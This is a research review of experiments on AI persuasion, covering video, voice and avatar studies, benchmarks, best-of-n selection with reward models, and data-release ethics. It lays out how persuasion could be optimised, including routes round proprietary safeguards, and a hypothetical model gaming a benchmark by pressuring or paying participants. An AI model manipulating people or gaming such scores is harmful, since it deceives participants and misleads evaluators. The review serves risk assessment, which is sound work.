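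The estimates for individual pairs of models in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) vary just as much. In two of its settings, Gemini 3.1 had a clear positive effect on Gemma 4-31B, with estimates of 0.67 and 0.48. In a third, the estimate for the same pair was −0.30, so the attempt seems to have backfired. In that third setting, Gemini 3.1's estimated effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini was exactly zero.

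Several other pairs also have an estimate of exactly zero with a standard error of zero. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had no measured effect on Sonnet 4.6 in 80 observations or on GPT-5.4 Mini in 71. Real data almost never average out so exactly, so most likely the outcome never changed in those pairs. A test can't rank persuaders if the target model never responds to persuasion, because the best and worst persuaders get the same score.

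Testing models in both roles separates skill at persuading from resistance to persuasion. In *Persuade Me If You Can* (2026), another text-only study, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally effective as persuaders, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. A leaderboard that tested only one role would have missed one of these results, and neither role measures how people respond to the models.

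## Do images, voice and video persuade people more than text?

Answering this question requires experiments on people that change the medium but keep the argument the same. The experiments so far suggest that video persuades slightly more than a transcript of the same video, and that a talking avatar sometimes persuades more than a typed chat. The largest and most careful studies of AI persuasion used text alone, so they are evidence of how persuasive AI can be but don't measure what images or a voice would add.

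### The experiment that would answer the question

Suppose researchers want to know whether a video is more persuasive than text in arguing for a ban on smoking in parks. They first ask people to rate their support for a ban from 0 to 100. Then they randomly assign each person to read the argument, hear it, watch it as a video, or see something unrelated. Everyone rates their support again immediately afterward and a month later.

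Random assignment matters because people who choose to watch a video may already differ from people who choose to read. The control group shows how much answers change without any attempt to persuade. If the persuader is a chatbot, the control group should also talk to one, about a neutral topic, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of talking to a chatbot for persuasion. The follow-up shows whether any change in opinion lasts.

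*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used most of this design for text. Participants rated a political issue on a 0–100 scale, then either talked with a model or read a message written by one, and immediately rated the issue again. Adding a video or spoken version would change little of the procedure.

Keeping the argument the same is harder. If the video shows a toddler picking up a cigarette end, a transcript leaves out part of the argument. Adding a description of the scene restores the information but makes the text clumsy. Researchers also have to choose between holding the information constant and adapting the content to each medium. Holding it constant isolates the effect of the medium, but adapting it is closer to what a campaign would do, since a writer with a full page would include statistics that don't fit in a thirty-second video.

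### How many people it takes

The required sample depends on the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect. For two groups, the usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. If the standard deviation is 25 points and the researchers want to detect a 2-point advantage for video, they need 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4, or about 2,450 people per group.

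Asking people for their view beforehand greatly reduces the number of people the experiment needs. Most of the spread in the final answers comes from what people already thought, and researchers can subtract the part that the first answer predicts. This multiplies the required sample by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between the first and final answers. If r is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, so each group needs about 880 people, and the four groups in the smoking experiment need about 3,500 in total instead of 9,800. If half of them don't return for the follow-up, the researchers have to start with twice as many.

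### Political video against a transcript

The strongest direct evidence on whether video persuades people more than text comes from Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues (2021), in *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text*. They ran two experiments with 7,609 Americans in total. The first used 48 political advertisements on issues such as climate change and the minimum wage, and the second used 24 popular YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, they randomly assigned people to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or see neither. Most people saw three or four messages, which produced 26,584 responses.

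People then rated their agreement with the message's main claim on a five-point scale. Those who had watched or read the message also rated whether the event in it had really happened and how likely they were to share it. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | Video against text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
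| Agreement with the claim | Video against text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Willingness to share | Video against text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Agreement with the claim | Text against no message | 0.07 | 0.14 |

On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, video's advantage in agreement would be 2 points for the advertisements and just under 3 for the COVID-19 clips. That is small, as the paper's title suggests, but reading the transcript of an advertisement moved people by only 0.07 standard deviations. The video therefore had about twice the effect of the text, which would matter to a campaign that pays for each viewer.

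Video had a much larger effect on whether people believed an event happened than on whether they agreed with the message. One message showed the US senator Bernie Sanders calling for free public college. Someone who becomes more certain that Sanders said this has no new reason to agree with him. But some videos persuade by convincing people that an event happened. If a fabricated clip shows a minister taking a bribe, a viewer who believes the clip will probably change their mind about the minister.

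Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that concern about video misinformation, including deepfakes (realistic fake footage), may be somewhat premature. Their results support this only for videos in which a speaker makes an argument. All their clips were genuine, and they call for tests with fabricated footage. For a fake video of a bribe, their finding that people believe video more than text is probably more relevant than their finding on persuasion.

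Video's advantage in ordinary use could also be smaller or larger than the experiment found. A transcript with descriptions of the visuals is duller than a good newspaper article, so comparing video with better-written text might narrow the gap. But participants had to look at whatever the researchers gave them. On social media, a video may catch the attention of people who would have scrolled past the text, and this could matter more than a 2-point difference among people who pay attention to both. The difference might also fade over time, since the researchers measured attitudes only once, immediately after each message.

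Outside politics, *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* tested an obesity-prevention programme on Dutch adults. Compared with a control group, people who received either version ate less, but only those who received the video version had a significantly lower body mass index. The paper's conclusion that video worked better is less well supported than it seems, because two versions with almost the same effect can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. People did rate the video version as more useful.

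### Voices and avatars

In 2024, OpenAI tested how GPT-4o's voice affected the hypothetical party preferences of over 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. Participants either listened to a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, and the speaker was either the AI or a human. The AI's clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. After a week, little of the AI's effect remained (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips).

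This test compared AI voices with human voices, not voice with text. In a separate test, OpenAI compared how well GPT-4o's text and articles by professional writers changed people's opinions on selected political topics. The model's text wasn't more persuasive than the articles overall, but it was in three of twelve cases. OpenAI rated the model's text as marginally "medium" risk for persuasion and its voice as "low". The two tests measured different things and made different comparisons, so the ratings can't show that speaking made the model less persuasive. The ratings are also for a model from 2024, so they are little evidence of how persuasive the voices of newer systems are.

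A more recent experiment compares avatars with text directly. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) randomly assigned 576 Americans to six groups of about 95. Four groups had a spoken conversation about sustainability with an animated avatar: a beluga whale, a likeness of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson, or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed to a text chatbot, and the sixth had no conversation. Before and after, participants made a hypothetical choice in each of four product categories between two equally priced products, one with less packaging.

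The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman avatar and the text chatbot, because both had an ordinary identity, parallel instructions and the same facts. People who spoke to the avatar chose 0.40 more low-packaging products out of four than people who typed to the chatbot (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.67). But the chatbot did no better than no conversation. Both the avatar and the chatbot had instructions to hold a neutral, everyday conversation, so the avatar might have less of an advantage over a chatbot that argued hard.

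The result for attitudes is less clear. On a seven-point scale of environmental attitudes, the woman's advantage over the chatbot was 0.11, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.29. On a 100-point scale, the interval would run from about −1 to 5, so it includes both no advantage and one about twice as large as video's advantage in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues. Groups of 95 are too small to distinguish between these possibilities. By the sample-size formula, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points, or 6 if earlier answers correlated at 0.8 with later ones.

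The avatar's identity may matter more than the presence of a face and a voice. In an exploratory comparison, the whale raised environmental attitudes by 0.31 more than the unnamed woman did, although both were talking avatars. The whale described what was happening to its own home and pod, so its advantage could come from that story, its looks or both. The design also can't separate the effects of the avatar's picture, its voice, and speaking instead of typing.

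The experiment also shows why a control group is necessary. People who had no conversation chose an average of 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, perhaps because the questionnaire had made them think about the environment. Those who talked to an avatar chose 0.89 to 1.07 more, depending on the group. Without the control group, the researchers would have estimated the avatars' effect at about twice its actual size. None of the avatars significantly raised the share of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause.

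About two months later, 287 people returned. Only the whale group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group, by 0.66, and it didn't choose significantly more than the other avatar groups. Participants could repeat their assigned conversation in between, so this doesn't show that the effect of a single conversation lasted two months.

*Future You* (2025) found no advantage for voice or avatars over text in making people more hopeful. Participants reflected on their goals with an AI version of their future selves, through text, voice or an avatar. Hope rose by 0.33 points with text and by 0.37 with either voice or an avatar. Nobody in these conversations was arguing for a position, so the result may not carry over to political persuasion.

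These experiments don't isolate the effect of still images, which most of the benchmarks use. For example, Meguellati and colleagues tested phone advertisements in which both versions had a picture, so people's choices can't show how much either picture added to its text.

### Why strong text results may not carry over to speech

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* is much stronger evidence of how much AI can change people's attitudes. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and includes a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first experiment, AI shifted attitudes by about 13 points more than the control conversation. It beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1), even though the debaters chose the issues, had eight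 hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

Video's advantage of 2 or 3 points over a transcript is small compared with those 13 points. The studies used different people and issues, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that a system that can answer objections may gain more persuasive power from conversation than from adding pictures to a fixed message.

The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to depend on how much it can write and how quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about the same length and speed as the debaters', it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Because length and speed were limited together, it isn't clear which mattered more. The researchers think the AI wins by supplying more information faster.

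If so, giving the AI a voice could make it less persuasive. At 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes almost two minutes to say, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. A spoken persuader would have to drop most of its facts, and it's unclear whether a warm voice would make up for the loss. A video could show some of the figures on the screen. An experiment that gave every medium the same script wouldn't measure this trade-off, so it would be worth also testing each medium at its best.

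The same study found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But the canvassers had to type, and they usually speak to people, so they might do much better on a doorstep.

### Changing minds and changing behaviour

A medium could also be better at changing opinions without being better at changing behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this for text with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

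The conversations lasted about seven minutes and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also made people more likely to give money to the organisation behind the petition. These are large effects for a short chat, although the researchers paid people to take part and signing a petition takes very little effort.

The researchers then compared versions with different models and instructions to see whether those that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

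These correlations are weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests, because each version contributes only one data point. With 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.5 and 0.5. With eight points, a measured correlation of 0.18 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.6 and 0.8. Researchers therefore can't assume that the two effects are closely related, but the experiments don't show that they are unrelated either.

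Comparing instructions directly gives more convincing evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give people information about the issue increased support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions. But the increase in signatures was about the same, at 12 and 13 percentage points. In the second experiment, the instruction to give information was again among the best at changing attitudes but produced the smallest increase in signatures (16.2 points). Letting the AI combine several techniques produced the largest (23.7 points).

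One likely reason is that the two outcomes depend on different people. Attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Someone who has always opposed nuclear weapons can't become much more opposed, but a conversation can get them to sign.

An image might be good at changing attitudes but bad at getting people to act, or the reverse. An animal lover learns nothing new from a photograph of a neglected dog, so it might barely change their answer on an attitude scale and still get them to sign a petition. The photograph would get a low score on a benchmark that only measured attitudes. A chart could change their answer without getting them to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test images, but their results are a strong argument for including a real action in any experiment that does.

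### Results from one domain or country

Experimenters also have to decide which topics to test and in which countries. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

The results differed between countries, and King reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another. The model was least effective on health. It is therefore risky to assume that video's small advantage in American political advertising also holds for, say, health campaigns in India.

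Across the nine studies, as in the policy conversations described earlier, how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how effectively it influenced people. So even a benchmark that counted manipulative images perfectly might not show which model is most persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues also argue that benchmarks can't fully capture manipulation, because an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their mind. They consider simulated users a poor substitute unless the simulation is realistic. They are right that a benchmark doesn't measure real changes of mind, but it could still predict them, just as a driving theory test could predict who will have an accident. Researchers can check whether a persuasion benchmark predicts anything about people.

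Google DeepMind's next studies will add image, audio and video "inputs", which may mean material that people give the model, such as a camera view of their face. Such input could help a model detect hesitation, but studying it would not show whether pictures made by the model persuade people. Other researchers could test generated pictures by adapting the materials that Google DeepMind has released, though they would probably need larger groups. If the nine studies divided people evenly among three conditions (the two sets of instructions and the information cards), each condition in a study had about 370 people. That is enough to detect a difference of about 3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25, if earlier answers correlated at 0.8 with later ones.

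### Have any benchmark scores passed such a test?

None of the image and video benchmarks described so far reports how well its scores predict attitude change relative to a randomised control group. Kim and colleagues collected only self-reported ratings for PVP, all the persuadees in MMPersuade were models, and nobody randomly assigned people to see the tweets in PersuasionBench.

The videos tested by Xiao and colleagues allow a partial check, because both people and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported how far the videos changed their position. Across the six systems, the shifts in people had a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the shifts in Gemini when it started at "strongly disagree". In both cases, CogenPVG produced the largest shifts, followed by its two simplified versions and then the three outside systems. This is encouraging, but six systems are very few, and the two storytelling systems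 were easy to beat.

Gemini was much less reliable at comparing versions of CogenPVG with different critics removed. It rated all four versions between 4.67 and 4.80 out of 5 for persuasiveness, a far narrower range than people's ratings. It also ranked the version without any critics last, while people ranked it second. The human ratings are an imperfect standard too, since agreement was only modest (a kappa of 0.325) between two rounds in which people compared pairs of videos.

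As with the photographs edited by Cherep and colleagues, automated scores may be good enough for rejecting weak material but poor for choosing between two strong candidates. Neither study measured attitudes against a control group, so this limited success concerns what people chose or reported, not how much the material changed their minds.

A proper check of PVP's scores would be affordable. Researchers could take four messages and choose ten images for each, with scores from low to high. For each message, participants would rate their attitude, see one image (or none, as a control), and then rate their attitude again. The researchers could then correlate the images' scores with their measured effects.

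The number of people per image determines how informative that correlation is. Suppose the true effects of the images for one message have a standard deviation of 2 points. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 and earlier answers correlate at 0.8 with later ones, 25 people per image would give each measured effect a standard error of 3 points. Most of the measured variation would then be noise, so even a score that ranked the images perfectly could reach a correlation of only about 0.55. With 225 people per image, the standard error would fall to 1 point and the highest likely correlation would rise to about 0.89. For each message, testing ten images and a control would require 2,475 people, slightly fewer than the 2,521 who rated the images in PVP.

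## Could a published benchmark be used to make models more persuasive?

A score that passed such a test would also help anyone who wanted to build a more persuasive system. They could use a benchmark in four ways:

- compare models and use the one that scores highest
- generate many drafts and keep the one that an automated evaluator prefers
- train a model on the examples that people rated highest
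- copy the strategies that did best

Experiments on people show that some of these methods make text more persuasive. For images, the evidence comes mostly from ratings and automated judges, and it suggests the gains would be small.

### Comparing models

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on people in two survey experiments and found that the models shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. A campaign could use this kind of comparison to choose a model. A developer could also score each new version of a model and keep the most persuasive one.

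A published benchmark could help someone choose the most persuasive model, but how much they would gain depends on how much the models differ. The best estimates come from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. In its three experiments, 76,977 UK adults had text conversations with 19 models about 707 political positions. Compared with a control group, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 11.8 points out of 100, GPT-4.5 by 10.5, Grok 3 by 9.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 8.6. Choosing the best of these four instead of picking one at random would add about 1.8 points on average.

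Size is a poor guide to choosing a persuasive model. The study estimates that ten times as much computation in a model's initial training adds only 1.6 points. The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, but they differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The researchers attribute the difference to post-training, the further training that developers do to shape a model's behaviour. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* also found that extra size helps less and less, in tests where people read one message instead of having a conversation. A campaign could therefore learn something from a ranking based on tests with people that it couldn't guess from the models' sizes. Researchers have not yet checked any image benchmark's ranking in this way.

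### Keeping the best of many drafts

Someone with an automated evaluator can make *n* drafts of a poster and keep the one with the highest score. A rough formula for the benefit is

expected gain = correlation × standard deviation × expected maximum of *n* draws

The last term is how many standard deviations the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve lies above the mean, on average. For 16 draws it is 1.77. The best evaluator that Kim and colleagues trained on PVP had a correlation of 0.25 with individual ratings. If those ratings have a standard deviation of 3, the expected gain is 0.25 × 3 × 1.77, or about 1.3 points on the 10-point scale.

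The formula works because a draft that is 1.77 standard deviations above average in the evaluator's scores should be only a quarter as far above average in people's ratings. Making more drafts helps less and less:

| Drafts | Expected maximum | Expected gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.4 |

The true gain is probably smaller. The correlation and the standard deviation both pool different viewers and messages, while a campaign chooses between pictures for one message. PVP's raters also differ in how generous they are. If raters' averages follow a bell curve, the spread that Lee and colleagues found in them implies a standard deviation of about 2. Removing these differences leaves a standard deviation of about √(3² − 2²) ≈ 2.2 among the pictures that one person rated. The gain from 16 drafts then falls to about 1.0,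 even if the correlation is still 0.25. But some of that correlation probably comes from recognising popular messages. With a correlation of 0.15, the gain would be about 0.6.

The drafts may also be more alike than the pictures in PVP, which illustrated many different reasons for each message. If a generator produces 16 similar pictures of a coughing man, the best one can't be much more persuasive than the rest, so even a perfect evaluator would help little.

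Selecting outputs by score also favors those the evaluator overrates. The formula allows for random errors, but not for a bias that matters more among the highest scores. For example, some VLMs overrate pictures of the object named in the message. With such an evaluator, the highest-scoring of four posters about smoking may show a cigarette and also be moving, while the highest-scoring of a thousand may only have the largest cigarette.

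Finally, the gain is in how motivated people say they feel. It's unclear whether a poster that scores 6 instead of 5 makes anyone more likely to quit.

### Testing selection on people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the strongest evidence that selecting among a model's replies can change people's attitudes, although it covers only text. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations in which they had measured how far people's opinions moved. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

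Choosing replies with a reward model added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that their developers had already post-trained gained only 0.6 points, from an average of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' replies vary less, so the reward model has less to choose from. Less variation corresponds to a smaller standard deviation in the formula.

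These gains may not carry over to posters. The reward model learned from measured changes of opinion, while PVP contains only ratings. The model also selected from 12 candidate replies at each turn, over an average of seven turns per conversation, whereas a campaign chooses a poster once.

In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg, one of the lead researchers, says that people can fine-tune very small, widely available models (train them further on chosen examples) to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. His claim makes the result sound more worrying than it is, because the small model relied on a reward model that was a fine-tuned GPT-4o, and OpenAI could cut off access to it. An open reward model might work just as well, though these experiments don't show that it would. If it did, people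 could avoid the safeguards on proprietary models, as the researchers fear.

### Training on successful examples

The same study fine-tuned the two Llama models on about 9,000 of its most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, which is not statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.23 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.7, so a large gain is unlikely. The training may have helped little because many of the conversations succeeded only because the person was easy to persuade. Copying what the model said to that person wouldn't help with someone more stubborn.

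PVP's fine-tuned image generator appeared to do slightly better than GPT-4o, but only according to an evaluator trained on the same ratings. PersuasionBench used much more data. Singh and colleagues trained Vicuna-1.5, an open text model with 13 billion parameters, on company tweets and their likes. The training tasks were to predict whether a tweet would get a low, medium or high number of likes, pick the more popular of two similar tweets, and write tweets that would get more likes.

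| Model | Predicting likes | Picking the more popular tweet | Writing (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 50.0% | – |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 62.1% | 1251 |
| 13B, trained on tweets and likes | 62.2% | 77.9% | 1195 |
| 13B, also trained on pairs of tweets | 61.3% | 80.9% | 1293 |

The trained models were clearly better at prediction. They kept most of their lead on companies that were not in the training data, so they hadn't just memorised which accounts were popular. But GPT-4o had seen only ten examples, and its result on the first task was poor. The middle group covers the 30th to the 80th percentile of likes, so if the test tweets were spread in the same way, a program that always answered "medium" would be right half the time and would beat GPT-4o.

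Better prediction didn't guarantee better writing. The model trained only on tweets and likes easily beat GPT-4o at prediction, but its writing score on Elo, a rating system from chess, was 56 points lower, so GPT-4o would win about 58% of comparisons. When Singh and colleagues also trained the model on pairs of tweets, it learned to turn a less popular tweet into a more popular one. It then led GPT-4o by 42 points, enough to win about 56% of comparisons. When the models improved only the picture, by writing descriptions, the best trained version would win about 55%.

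Even this lead is uncertain, because the judge was another model that Singh and colleagues had trained on the same data, including the test set. The judge and the writer could have learned the same patterns, such as including hashtags, whether or not those patterns attract likes. A fairer test would be to post both models' tweets from the same accounts and count the likes.

The paper includes some data on people, but uses them to test prediction. In one test, the models received a person's initial opinion and an AI-written argument, and predicted the person's final opinion. The predictions correlated with people's actual final opinions at 0.51 for GPT-4o, 0.47 for the trained model and 0.07 for Vicuna before training. Training on tweets seems to have helped with a quite different task, though not enough to match GPT-4o. But a program that repeated the initial opinion might also do well, since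 one short argument probably changes most people's opinions only slightly. A better test would have the models predict how much each person's opinion changed.

### Copying documented strategies

Anyone who reads a paper's results can copy the strategies that worked, even if the researchers release no data. In PVP, images that showed the viewer's own negative emotions got ratings about 1.2 points above average. Making only that kind of image might therefore raise ratings by nearly as much as choosing the best of 16 drafts would, even on the optimistic estimate. Like that estimate, this one has the weakness of relying on ratings.

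The results for attitude change are more mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, produced an effect of 8.3 points. An instruction to use facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points, an increase of 27%. But two strategies that political scientists developed for changing people's minds did worse than the basic prompt. One is moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own moral values. The other is deep canvassing, which encourages people to reflect through a long, sympathetic conversation.

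Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that two well-known strategies, tailoring messages to the reader and using interactive messages to make people think harder about the issue, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A published strategy may therefore be useless to someone who copies it, particularly if the only evidence for it is that it often appeared in persuasive conversations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports associations of this kind and notes that only random assignment could show whether the strategies cause persuasion.

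Adding more information may be less persuasive in images than in text. In the levers experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A photograph of a smoker and his daughter can convey only one or two claims, although an infographic can hold several.

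A fixed message also gives the persuader no chance to respond. A 200-word text by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, while a conversation with the same model moved them by about 9. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect was still present a month later. These results give some idea of how much less persuasive a poster is because its maker can't answer objections, although the study didn't test pictures.

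### The cost in accuracy

The methods that made models more persuasive in these experiments tended to make them less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professionals, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was prompted to give facts and 78% with other prompts. Selecting replies with the reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, which didn't make the models more persuasive, increased it by 4.9 points.

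The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, personalisation and post-training:

| Measure | Average version | Most persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among those who initially disagreed | 15 points | 26 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

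On these figures, the most persuasive version makes about seven inaccurate claims in a conversation, compared with about one for the average version.

The false claims may not be what persuades people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, its conversations were no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it wasn't a strong test. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones.

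A developer who optimised a model for persuasion could make it less truthful without meaning to. Images could become misleading in a similar way. For example, the image editor used by Cherep and colleagues added luxury furniture to photographs of hotels. A benchmark that scores only persuasiveness would reward such edits, so benchmarks should also report whether the content is true.

### Do advertisers already have better data?

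One argument for publishing is that advertisers wouldn't learn much, because they already have far more data than any academic benchmark. For example, *Design Your Ad* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PAd1M, a dataset built from the click histories of 1,145,371 users of the Chinese online retailer JD.com, who had clicked on 18.9 million product images and texts. That is more than 150 times the number of ratings in PVP, which has about 120,000. The click records also show what people did while shopping instead of what they said in a survey.

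Clicks on products are poor data for many kinds of persuasion. Someone who clicks on a lipstick advertisement may have been looking for lipstick anyway. Xu and colleagues judge a generated advertisement by how similar it is to one the user clicked, so an exact copy would get a perfect score even if the user would have clicked on any lipstick. The dataset also can't show which picture would make someone stop smoking or change their vote. PVP is much smaller, but it covers health and safety messages that a retailer has little reason to test.

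Detailed personal histories may also help less than their size suggests. In the levers experiments, giving models information about the person they were talking to increased persuasion by only 0.4 points on average. People's tastes in shopping may vary more than their responses to political arguments, so personalisation could still help advertisers more.

The argument is strongest for a company like JD.com, which can try out advertisements on its own customers, and much weaker for a small campaign or a group of scammers with no customers to study. How much publication helps these groups depends on what it would cost them to collect the data themselves. PVP's raters cost about $7,300, which many such groups could afford, so publishing the ratings saves them little. The reward model in the levers experiments needed 56,283 conversations. At an average of nine minutes each, those take about 8,400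 hours, or $84,000 at $10 an hour. Publishing conversations with measured changes of opinion would therefore save a would-be manipulator more money and give them better training data.

AISI says there is currently little evidence of anyone using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale. This is mildly reassuring, but such use could be hard to detect, and persuasive systems will probably become cheaper to build.

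### Would people just game the benchmark?

Another objection is that developers would soon find ways to raise their scores on any strict persuasion benchmark without making their models more persuasive. The benchmark would then be useless for measuring progress, but it would also be less dangerous, since a model trained to score well on it wouldn't be much better at changing people's minds.

A serious problem with training a generator against an automated judge is that the judge may not respond as people do. CogenPVG's videos, for example, persuaded Gemini 2.5 Pro much more than they persuaded people. A generator trained to persuade Gemini could learn whatever Gemini responds to, and most of that might have no effect on people.

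But the levers experiments show that optimising against an automated score can work. The reward model was an imperfect predictor, yet when the open models wrote the replies, the ones it selected moved new participants by an extra 2.3 points. In the second experiment, the same method had no measurable effect on the proprietary models (−0.08 points). Choosing between 12 replies is mild optimisation, and training a model on the same score for weeks could expose many more of the score's errors.

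A benchmark that tests every system on new people is harder to game, but a model could still tell participants that the researchers are hoping for a high answer, or offer them money to move the slider. Researchers could forbid these tricks, check the transcripts and ask the same people again a month later. But the harder it is to raise the score without changing people's minds, the more useful the score is to someone who wants to train a persuasive model. Keeping participants' data private would make it harder for developers to train on that data, but they could still repeatedly submit new versions and keep the one that scores best.

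## What have authors released, and how did they justify it?

Kim and colleagues say anyone can download each participant's ratings, along with their age, gender, habits and questionnaire scores. Google DeepMind published what other researchers need to repeat its experiments, but Akbulut and colleagues say only that they "aim to" release their data. Qiu and colleagues promised to release scripts for MMPersuade.

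The table compares these three releases with the labels from *Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements*, which MIDAS Research hosts. Most of the entries are based on the researchers' announcements, so some of the files may not be available yet.

| | PVP | MMPersuade | Google DeepMind's studies | Advertisement labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimuli | DALL-E images, and links to Google images | Prompts and examples; unclear for the full set of images and videos | Policies, information cards and task texts | Labels for existing advertisements |
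| People's responses | Ratings from 0 to 10 | None, apart from quality checks | Planned | Strategy labels, no ratings |
| Viewer profiles | Age, gender, habit, personality, values | None | Unclear | None |
| Code | Yes | Scripts promised on publication | Platform for running experiments | Yes |
| Trained evaluator | Not announced | None (GPT-4o is the judge) | None (the judge is a prompted model) | Not announced |
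| Licence | MIT | Unclear | Apache 2.0 for the platform | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| Access | Open | Unclear | Open | Open |
| Stated safeguard | ID numbers instead of names, and a promise of no other use | Synthetic media, and advice to use the results for protection | Dangerous topics left out of the research | No commercial use |

### PVP's licence and its promise

The MIT licence, which was designed for software, lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A betting company could train an image generator on PVP's ratings and aim the pictures at people who are trying to stop gambling without breaking the licence.

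In the paper's ethics statement, Kim and colleagues promise that the data "will not be used for purposes other than this study". They can't keep that promise, because they have already allowed other people to do almost anything with the data. The promise also conflicts with the rest of the paper, where they present the dataset as a resource for other researchers and call the study "a springboard for future research". Lee and colleagues have since trained judges on the ratings, and Park and Kim have tested VLMs on the images. Both are sensible uses of PVP, but they fall outside the original study.

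The promise may cover only the researchers' own conduct, or only files that contain participants' names. What the participants agreed to matters more. Kim and colleagues say the survey company obtained consent to use anonymised personal information. If the consent form mentioned public release, the ethics statement is just badly worded, but if the form repeated the promise, publishing the dataset broke it. A stricter licence wouldn't fully fix this, because people who already have a copy under the MIT licence could probably keep using it.

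Kim and colleagues say little about misuse in their ethics statement. They note that images tailored to people's psychology could influence their behaviour and decisions, and leave it to future research to find uses that fit ethical principles. This is less surprising given that they released PVP because they regard the lack of datasets like it as a bottleneck in building personalised persuasive systems. An anti-smoking campaign and a betting company would use the dataset in the same way, so it is hard to see what technical restriction would stop only the betting company.

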